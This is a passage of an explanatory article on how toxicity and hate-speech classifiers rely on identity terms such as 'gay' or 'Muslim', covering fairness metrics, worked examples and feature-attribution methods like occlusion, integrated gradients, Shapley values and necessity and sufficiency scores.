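# Feature attribution as a measure of how far text classifiers rely on identity terms, and how debiasing changes it

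## What does it mean for a text classifier to rely on identity terms?

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is abusive. Websites use these classifiers to hide comments or send them to a human moderator. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained one on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am gay" a score of 0.915 and "I am straight" a score of 0.085, although neither sentence is abusive and they differ in only one word. The classifier was decent by the usual standard, labelling 95.5% of test comments correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached about 90% because only about one comment in ten was toxic.

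Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman". Slurs belong in a separate class because a slur is itself reasonable evidence of abuse. A classifier relies on identity terms to the extent that its output depends on the ones in the text. Attribution methods measure this dependence by giving each word a score for its part in a prediction. Checking whether these scores track unfair treatment requires a separate measure of unfair treatment, based only on the classifier's outputs.

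### Scores, thresholds and errors

Toxicity and hate speech overlap but are not the same. Raters of the Wikipedia comments marked as toxic anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower and means abuse aimed at people because of a protected characteristic such as religion or sex. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) audited four language models with HateCheck, a suite of test sentences. One of them, "You are human garbage", is toxic, but HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it attacks no protected group.

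To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores at or above it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify, a public package of toxicity models, and 0.5 for another public classifier. With a threshold of 0.95, Liu and Avci's classifier would not have flagged "I am gay", but it would also have missed more real abuse.

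A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags. A false negative is an abusive text that it passes. The corresponding rates are

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{abusive texts passed}}{\text{all abusive texts}}.$$

The false positive proportion (FPP), a related measure with a different denominator, is the share of all texts containing a given word, abusive or not, that are false positives. FPP therefore falls when a larger share of the texts containing the word are abusive, even if the classifier treats the harmless ones as before.

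Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier mostly flags harmless text or misses harmful text. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, flagged 85% of harmless items and missed only 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. One of the harmless items Llama flagged was a self-disclosure, but that alone is poor evidence that the model relies on identity terms, because it flagged most harmless text of every kind.

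### Where the association comes from

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to word counts in their training data of 127,820 Wikipedia comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, and "homosexual" appeared in 0.8% and 0.2%. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). "Black" appeared in 0.7% of the toxic comments and 0.6% of comments overall, so the same calculation gives about 11%, slightly above the 9.6% average.

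A classifier learns to use any cue that lowers its training error, and in these data the presence of "gay" was a good cue for toxicity. Only harmless comments containing the word could weaken that association, and there were too few of them. Toxic comments also tend to be short, and the classifier was sensitive to length, so a three-word sentence containing "gay" was probably close to the worst case.

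Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the data. They added 4,620 samples from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, so that at each text length, comments containing each over-represented term were toxic as often as comments in the whole dataset. A control model received 4,620 randomly chosen samples. The spread of false positive rates across identity terms fell by 29% with the targeted additions and rose slightly in the control, while performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The skewed counts therefore cause a good part of the bias, but most of the spread remained after the correction.

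Much of the skew comes from how people collect abusive text. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, found personal attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments. To get enough examples, they added comments written around the time that Wikipedia blocked a user for attacking others, of which 16.9% were attacks. Collectors of hate speech often search by keyword for the same reason, as the *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on a later debiasing method notes. A search for words that accompany attacks on a group finds the group's name alongside the attacks, but misses ordinary conversation that uses the name. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, say the skew may also come from the make-up of the forum's users or the prejudices of the people who label the comments. Random sampling doesn't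 remove the skew, because people who attack a group tend to name it. Classifiers trained on a random sample of posts from the social network Gab were still oversensitive to group names.

### Who bears the errors, and whether they persist

A false positive harms different people depending on how the site uses the score. Dixon and colleagues give some examples. If the site deletes every comment that scores above the threshold, people find it harder to write about being gay. If moderators review every comment before publication, highest score first, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other writers wait longer. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in one batch, the classifier's bias may harm no writer. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, also point to readers whom a classifier does not adequately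 protect from harassment.

Developers of language models now also use classifiers of this kind to filter training text and screen the models' outputs, so the harm can occur at an earlier stage. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran such systems on web sentences and found that Llama-Guard, a screening model from Meta, flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people against 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. In a subset of 500 sentences, chosen to over-represent cases where the systems disagreed, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the screening models flagged. The two groups of sentences also differed in their other words. A plain list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the transgender sentences against 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so part of the gap probably comes from the words around the identity term.

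Classifiers trained on labelled comments still make more errors on comments that mention identity groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, on 160,000 comments from news sites. Its overall error rate was 5.35%. The error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no group. The gap was 16.7 points for black people, 16.5 for gay and lesbian people and 3.8 for Christians. These gaps are large, although some of the groups appear in few test comments (129 for gay and lesbian people).

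Prompted language models seem to rely on identity terms differently. Wang and Song tested four of these models on 421 HateCheck sentence templates, filling each with seven groups in turn so that only the identity term varied. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. False positive rates differed little between groups, although a modest difference would be hard to detect with only 96 harmless templates. On this evidence, the models still depend on identity terms mainly by missing hate against women, and much less by flagging harmless sentences such as "I am gay".

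### Correlation, reliance and unequal outcomes

An identity term can correlate with the abusive label in the data, the classifier can use the term, and groups can end up with different error rates. These facts often occur together, but none of them reliably implies another.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) show that correlation in the training data can be a poor predictor of a classifier's behaviour. They trained a classifier on different selections from a collection of tweets. In the full training set, the correlation between the toxic label and non-offensive mentions of minority groups was 0.045, and the classifier flagged 10.2% of harmless tweets with such mentions. Training on tweets that are easy for a model to learn gave a lower rate, 5.9%, even though the correlation was higher, at 0.077. Training on hard tweets,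 where the correlation was only 0.008, gave a rate of 6.3%. A classifier can base its labels on other words in the text, and a pretrained model also has associations learned from unlabelled text.

A classifier can also rely on identity terms while treating groups the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replaced every identity term on their list with the same placeholder before training a classifier. The original classifier had given "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. With the placeholder, both scored 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. The placeholder on its own scored 0.54, so mentioning any listed identity still counted as evidence of toxicity.

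Error rates can differ between groups for reasons other than the identity term. One of Wang and Song's models flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes only for some groups. On identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

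### Measuring unequal outcomes

Dixon and colleagues built a test set from templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", filling the blank with each identity term in turn, and compared the error rates for each term with the overall rate. With *T* as the set of terms, the false positive and false negative equality differences are

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|, \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|.$$

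A value of zero means every term has the same rate. These metrics are sums over terms, so they grow with the number of terms, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their baseline. This exceeds the maximum possible for 51 terms in one run, so the figure seems to pool their ten training runs. Liu and Avci report 2.77 on similar templates.

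Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, apply the same idea to real comments. Their group disparity is

$$\text{Disp}_m = \sum_{g \in G} |m_g - \bar{m}_G|,$$

where *m* is accuracy, FPR or FNR, *G* is a set of groups such as Christian, Muslim and Jewish, and the reference point is the average over the groups.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues prefer measures based on the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. To look for false positives, they compute it on harmless texts that mention the group and abusive texts that do not. In Surana's experiment, this figure was 0.764 for black people, against an ordinary AUC of 0.940, so harmless comments about black people often scored higher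 than abusive comments that did not mention them.

Substitution tests take another route. They hold the sentence fixed, swap the identity term and record the change in the score. For a classifier *f*, a text *x* and the set Φ(*x*) of its swapped versions, Garg and colleagues define the counterfactual token fairness gap as

$$\text{Gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)} \, |f(x) - f(x')|.$$

It averaged 0.140 for their original classifier on short harmless comments. Wang and colleagues use a close relative, individual unfairness:

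$$\text{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}(x^{(g')}) \right|.$$

Here *g* is the group that the text names, *x*^(*g′*) is the text with group *g′* in its place, and the subscript means that the probability is for the class the classifier predicted for the original text. The absolute value applies to the average, so a rise in probability for one substitute group can cancel a fall for another.

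Prabhakaran and colleagues swapped the names of famous people in sentences and compared the toxicity scores. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. They measured the average change that one name causes and the standard deviation and range of scores across names. They also measured how often decisions changed, as the fraction of sentences flagged before or after a swap that were flagged in only one of the two cases. The range of scores averaged only about 0.10 per sentence, but the fraction of changed decisions was 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold, because a small shift in score can reverse the label of a text near the threshold.

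A substitution test is valid only if the swapped sentence deserves the same label as the original. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which deserve different labels because only the first is a common insult, so they concentrate on harmless comments. Substitution tests and error rates can also disagree, since a classifier may correctly label every text that people actually write but fail on swapped versions that nobody writes. Wang and colleagues found a disagreement between the measures when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on extra copies of texts with the groups swapped. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, while the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88.

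### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 faces 100 harmless and 100 abusive texts for each of three identity terms.

| Identity term | Harmless texts flagged | Abusive texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 30 | 5 |
| Jewish | 12 | 10 |
| Christian | 6 | 15 |

The overall FPR is 48/300 = 0.16, and FPED is 0.14 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.28. The overall FNR is 0.10, and FNED is 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10. Group disparity gives the same two values because the groups are of equal size. Accuracy across the three groups is 0.825, 0.89 and 0.895, a disparity of only 0.09, because fewer false negatives on "Muslim" partly offset the extra false positives. The FPP for "Muslim" is 30/200 = 0.15, half its FPR.

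Take the sentence "My neighbour is Jewish", with a toxicity score of 0.48. Replacing "Jewish" with "Muslim" raises the score to 0.62, and replacing it with "Christian" lowers it to 0.22. The gap of Garg and colleagues is the average size of these two changes, 0.14 and 0.26, which is 0.20. Individual unfairness is the difference between 0.48 and the average score of the two substitutes, 0.42, which is 0.06. Only the change to "Muslim" reverses the decision, even though it moves the score less.

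### The text collections

Four collections supply most of the evidence on identity terms and attribution.

- Wikipedia talk-page comments come from discussions between editors from 2004 to 2015. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people label each of about 116,000 comments for personal attacks, and Dixon and colleagues used toxicity labels on comments from the same source.
- Civil Comments holds nearly 2 million reader comments, 450,000 of them with labels for the identities they mention, as Borkan and colleagues describe. The comments appeared on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).
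- The Gab Hate Corpus is a random sample of 27,655 posts from Gab, a network with a high rate of hate speech. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) the training part has 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hateful.
- Stormfront consists of single sentences from a white supremacist forum. The same 2020 paper trained on 7,896 of them, 1,059 hateful.

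## How is a classifier's reliance on identity terms scored?

Most attribution methods need a comparison input to score a word's part in a prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define each contribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the words. They argue that people assign blame similarly, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. But it isn't obvious what a sentence should look like without one of its words. Most methods replace the word, and the score depends on the replacement.

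The differences are easiest to see in a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Let *g* be 1 if a text contains an identity term and 0 otherwise, and let *h* be 1 if it contains a hostile word. The classifier computes

$$s = -2 + 1.5g + 1h + 2gh.$$

Here *s* is the logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

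| The text contains | Logit | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | −2 | 0.12 |
| The identity term only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The hostile word only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The identity term enters the formula twice. The 1.5 is the term's effect on its own, which raises the score of even a harmless sentence such as "My neighbour is Muslim". The 2*gh* is an interaction, which counts only when the hostile word is also present. A hate speech classifier needs such an interaction because it has to take account of the target. As Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not. A measure of undue reliance should therefore leave out the interaction and return 1.5 for the text with both words, but none of the common attribution methods does.

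### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one word with a meaningless token and records the change in the output:

$$\phi_i^{\text{occ}} = s(x) - s(x_{-i}),$$

where *x*₋ᵢ is the text with word *i* replaced. In the example, the logit is 2.5 with both words and −1 without the identity term, so *g* scores 3.5. The hostile word scores 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. The two scores add up to 6.5, although removing both words lowers the logit by only 4.5, because each score includes the whole interaction.

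The replacement can be a padding token (the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length), BERT's mask token, or nothing. Balkır and colleagues object to deletion because it leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. The mask token has a similar problem, since it appears in BERT's pretraining but not when the model is trained on the classification task. In both cases the output may change because the text looks strange rather than because the word is gone. Other researchers have used BERT to fill the gap with a plausible word, but it predicts the original word about half the time, so predictable words get low scores however important they are. For example, BERT would probably put "Muslim" back into "the Muslim Brotherhood".

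Occlusion can also miss a term that appears twice. Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the logit if a text contains "Muslims" at least once. If the word occurs twice, masking either occurrence alone leaves the logit unchanged, so each scores 0. Masking both together gives the correct score of 3.

### Sampling and Occlusion

An occlusion score describes a word in one particular sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, illustrate this with sentiment analysis. In a sentence containing "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, because the sentence becomes less negative without it. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), averages over other contexts. A language model replaces the *N* words around the target with plausible alternatives, the classifier scores the new text with and without the target, and the procedure repeats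 *K* times:

$$\phi_i^{\text{SOC}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ s(x^{(k)}) - s(x^{(k)}_{-i}) \right].$$

Here *x*^(*k*) is the text with the *k*-th set of sampled neighbours, and a padding token again replaces the target. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and 10 neighbouring words. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* used 20 of each to analyse a classifier and 5 of each during training. It took the classifier's output to be the logit for hate minus the logit for non-hate.

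The identity term in the example scores 1.5 + 2*q*, where *q* is the share of sampled contexts that contain the hostile word. The score is 1.7 if the word appears in one in ten samples, 2.5 if it appears in half, and 3.3 if it appears in nine in ten. The same hate speech paper describes SOC as eliminating the effect of combining a word with its context, but in this example SOC only averages the effect.

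The value of *q* depends on the language model. Jin and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's training corpus, and it uses the target word as context when it fills in the neighbours. If people in that corpus mostly name a group to attack it, the model will tend to put hostile words around the name, and more of the interaction will enter the score. Skew in the training data can therefore affect the measurement as well as the classifier. Words outside the sampled window stay the same, so a hostile word 15 words away still counts in full when *N* is 10.

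To test the method, Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear model that ignores word order. For a BERT sentiment classifier, the correlation was 0.63 with SOC and 0.22 with plain occlusion. This test favours SOC because a linear coefficient is also a kind of average over contexts. The result is good evidence that SOC finds words that matter in general, but weaker evidence that it explains why a classifier flagged a particular comment.

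### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that it can adjust continuously. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as these numbers change:

$$\phi_i^{\text{grad}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \phi_i^{\text{I×G}} = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}.$$

A plain gradient has no baseline, because it measures only the effect of a tiny change to the word's embedding. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same. In the example, the slope for *g* is 1.5 + 2*h* = 3.5. Since *g* = 1, input times gradient is also 3.5. This equals the occlusion score because the logit is linear in *g* when *h* is fixed. A real network is not linear in this way, so the two scores usually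 differ.

The slope at the input can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns *x* an attribution of zero even though the output depends entirely on it.

Toxicity probabilities level off in the same way near 1. In the example, the gradient of the probability with respect to *g* is 3.5 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.25. If other insults in the text add 4 to the logit, the gradient drops to 0.005, and occlusion measured on the probability drops from 0.66 to 0.05. The identity term's effect on the logit is unchanged, but the classifier now seems to rely on it very little in a very abusive text. Liu and Avci score the probability and the hate speech paper scores logits, so their numbers are not comparable.

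Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by adding up slopes on the way from a baseline *x*′ to the real input:

$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients moves every word from the baseline to its real value at the same pace. In the example, *g* and *h* both equal α along the way, so the slope for *g* is 1.5 + 2α, which averages to a score of 2.5. The hostile word scores 2. The scores add up to 4.5, which equals the difference between the logits of the text and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It means the method divides the interaction effect among the words without counting it twice.

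In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Liu and Avci used 50. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact value. If the program takes the slope at the end of each step, the identity term scores 2.6 with 10 steps and 2.52 with 50. The approximation is easy to check because, by completeness, the scores should add up to the known difference in output.

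Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text, and recommend checking that the network's output there is close to zero, so that the attribution scores add up to roughly the whole output. Liu and Avci instead describe the baseline as an input that should leave the classifier uncertain. For a toxicity classifier, the first baseline should give a probability near 0, and the second a probability near 0.5. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

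The mathematical case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Two of them matter for identity terms. A word that doesn't affect the output should score zero, and two networks that give the same output for every input should produce the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that among methods of this type only integrated gradients also treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms. These results don't establish which baseline to use, or whether a fairness measure should divide an interaction equally.

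### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the words are the players and the logit is the payoff. Starting from the baseline, add the words one at a time in some order and record how much the logit changes when word *i* arrives. Its score is the average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shap}} = \sum_{S \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S) \right],$$

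where *W* is the set of all *n* words and *s*(*S*) is the logit when only the words in *S* are present. In the example there are two orders. If the identity term arrives first it adds 1.5, and if it arrives after the hostile word it adds 3.5, so its score is 2.5. The hostile word scores 2.

Integrated gradients gives the same values here, but it can disagree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller value all the way from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each variable half. They say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

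A 30-word comment has more than a billion subsets of words, so programs have to estimate Shapley values. The usual tool is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several estimation methods. KernelSHAP, the SHAP variant that works with any model, runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Each coefficient is the estimated score of one word. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that this approximation assumes the features are independent and the model is linear. Words in a sentence are far from independent, and many of the subsets are fragments that nobody would write. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar inputs distort the scores.

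### Attention weights

BERT and similar networks build up the representation of each position in a text by taking a weighted average over all positions. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where the vectors *q* and *k* are learned functions of the two positions and *d* is their length. To turn the weights into word scores, a program can take the weights that the classifier's summary position gives to each word and average them over the network's parallel attention heads. No baseline or replacement is involved. Wang and colleagues also test two variants that combine the layers. Attention rollout multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers, and attention flow treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and calculates how much can pass from each word to the output.

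Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word pushed the prediction towards toxicity or away from it. They also depend on how a network computes its output, so the formula in the two-word example does not determine an attention score. Two networks could implement that formula exactly and give the identity term different attention weights, which breaks the axiom that equal functions should receive equal scores.

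### What one score cannot separate

The table gives the scores for the text that contains both words. The scores in the SOC row hold if each word appears in half of the contexts sampled around the other.

| Method | What takes the word's place | Identity term | Hostile word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Padding or mask token | 3.5 | 3 |
| SOC | Padding token, with sampled neighbours | 2.5 | 2 |
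| Gradient | Nothing | 3.5 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | Zero embedding, assuming a constant slope | 3.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero embedding, approached in steps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Shapley values | Baseline token, averaged over subsets | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attention | Nothing | Undefined | Undefined |

More generally, if the identity term has an effect *a* of its own and an interaction *b* with the hostile word, occlusion returns *a* + *b* and Shapley values return *a* + *b*/2. An occlusion score of 3.5 fits the classifier above, but it also fits one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3.5. In this second classifier, the identity term has no effect unless a hostile word accompanies it, so "My neighbour is Muslim" gets a probability of 0.12, the same as a text with neither word. The first classifier gives it 0.38. Occlusion on hostile texts gives both classifiers the same score, although only the first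 unfairly raises the probability for the harmless sentence.

Scoring harmless texts separately partly solves this problem. When *h* = 0, occlusion, both gradient scores, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the identity term a score of 1.5. SOC still gives it 2.5, because its sampler puts hostile words into the text. The words in real comments don't divide so neatly into hostile and neutral, but averaging over harmless comments should include much less of the legitimate interaction than averaging over all comments.

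### From word scores to one measure

Gradient methods produce a number for every dimension of a word's embedding, often several hundred in total. Liu and Avci add these numbers up, which keeps the sign and preserves completeness. Wang and colleagues compare the mean with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose four dimensions contribute 3, −2, 1 and −1. Their sum is 1, their mean is 0.25 and their L2 norm is 3.87. If every sign flips, the sum becomes −1 but the L2 norm stays the same. The L2 norm therefore measures the strength of the output's response to the word but not its direction, and opposing contributions cannot cancel. The choice considerably affects how well the scores track unfair predictions.

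A text may contain several identity terms, and Wang and colleagues reduce their scores to one by taking the score with the largest absolute value. If *T*(*x*) is the set of positions of identity terms in text *x*, and *a*ⱼᶜ is the attribution of position *j* for class *c*, then

$$\text{reliance}(x, c) = a^c_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in T(x)} |a^c_j|.$$

The rule selects the score with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign. If three terms in a comment score 0.8, −1.1 and 0.3, the reliance is −1.1. The sum and the mean would both be 0, as if the classifier ignored the terms, even though they move its output in both directions. For occlusion, Wang and colleagues also tested a version that takes absolute values first, which would give 1.1. They found that sums and averages gave similar results, but that dividing each score by the total for the text worked less well than using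 the raw scores. One drawback of the maximum is that a text with more terms has more chances of producing a large score by accident.

Whether to keep the sign of an attribution score depends on the kind of bias being measured. Individual unfairness covers changes in either direction, so an absolute score suits it. False positives come only from a push towards toxicity, so the sign matters when measuring them. The class being scored matters too, because in a two-class classifier a push towards toxic is an equal push away from non-toxic. If the score is for the predicted class, a positive value therefore means a push towards toxic in some texts and towards non-toxic in others.

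Researchers describe a whole classifier by averaging each term's scores over a test set. Liu and Avci report the mean signed attribution of each term. For their original classifier this was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual", 0.071 for "queer" and 0.012 for "lesbian". The average across the vocabulary was −0.002, so 0.272 is far from typical and 0.012 is small. But a signed mean can hide reliance, because a term that scores 2 in half the texts and −2 in the rest averages zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute reliance when they compare whole classifiers.

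*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* ranks the words in the Gab test set by their mean SOC score and records how many places each word moves after debiasing. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, "islam" by 882 and "jews" by 773. Ranks allow comparison between classifiers whose scores are on different scales, but they discard the size of the change in score. Most words in a vocabulary have scores close to zero, so a small difference can move a word past hundreds of others. "Stayed" rose by 5,606 places, though it has no obvious connection to hate speech. Before debiasing, the top 20 included "nihon" and "nitrous". BERT splits rare words into pieces, and these two probably share their first piece with a racial slur.

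All of these measures depend on the list of identity terms. The same paper took its 25 terms from the words weighted most heavily toward hate in a linear classifier trained on Gab. The list includes "muslim", "jews" and "homosexual", and general words such as "race" and "religion", but leaves out "christian" and any word for disabled people. A list chosen this way omits terms that a simple model weights toward harmlessness, and it can also miss words that a more complex model uses. "Mosques" had the fourth-highest mean SOC score in the BERT classifier and "muhammad" the fifteenth, but neither is on the list.

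Wang and colleagues drew on word lists from earlier research and kept only texts that mention one group within each category, such as Muslims but not Christians or Jews. They also removed texts with slurs or insulting references to groups. These restrictions make the scores easier to interpret, but they exclude comments that compare groups, which are common in arguments about religion and race. A word list also cannot separate the different meanings of a word. In many kinds of text, "Black" names a colour far more often than a group, and those uses shift the word's average score towards the score for the colour.

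### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues replace the single score with two. A word is necessary for a prediction if changing it would change the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction would stay the same whatever the other words were. For a word *xᵢ* = *a* and a prediction *y*, they define

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big),$$

$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big).$$

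Here *c* is a text similar to the original, *a*′ is a different word, *y*′ is the other class, and the arrow means that the method forces the word into place. *N* is the probability that removing the word from a flagged text stops it from being flagged, and *S* is the probability that adding the word to an unflagged text gets it flagged. For a good classifier, "women" should be necessary but not sufficient for flagging "I hate women".

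In the two-word example, with a threshold of 0.5, the identity term has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Removing it lowers the logit to −1, so the classifier no longer flags the text. The term alone gives a logit of −0.5, which is too low for the text to be flagged. If its own effect were 2.5, the term alone would give a logit of 0.5 and sufficiency would be 1. Because the method uses only the final decisions, it misses an own effect that stays below the threshold. In the example, the own effect of 1.5 triples the probability for a harmless text, but neither score reflects this.

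The method estimates both scores by masking random subsets of words, which always include the target word for necessity and never include it for sufficiency. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and the classifier labels the results. The method gives more weight to texts with few changes, and each word is tested in about 100 altered texts. Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on posts that annotators had labelled as harmless. A model trained on all posts would often write a hateful sentence around the word "Muslims", the classifier would correctly flag it, and the method would wrongly attribute that label to the identity term. SOC has the same problem when its sampler generates hostile contexts. If SOC drew its contexts from a model of harmless text, *q* would be close to 0 and the identity term in the example would score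 close to 1.5.

They tested the method on six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate or abuse in general. They computed the scores on openly hateful HateCheck sentences that each classifier had flagged correctly. They then measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive statements about the same group. The results for "Muslims" follow, with each dataset named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

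| Training data and label | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP score | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data have almost the same SHAP score, but one flags 78% of the harmless statements and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflect the difference. LIME, another method that fits a linear model to altered copies of a text, gave "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, which flagged 78% of the harmless statements.

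SHAP does better over the full set of results than this pair suggests. Balkır and colleagues tested two groups, women and Muslims, which gives twelve combinations of classifier and group. Across these, the correlation with the share of harmless statements flagged works out at about 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.76 for SHAP. Twelve points from simple test sentences are limited evidence, but they favour sufficiency as the measure of the harmful kind of reliance.

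Low necessity indicates a different fault. The abuse classifier trained on the Founta data had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of the sentences that express dislike of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". None of the other five flagged more than 14%. A debiasing method that only lowers attribution could move a classifier towards this fault, because a single score falls whether the classifier loses the identity term's own effect or the useful interaction.

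### Sensitivity to concepts

Another way to separate the two effects is to control the context. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Procedural Fairness* for a public toxicity classifier that its developers had trained on Civil Comments in a way designed to reduce bias. The paper uses TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how a classifier responds to an idea rather than to a particular word.

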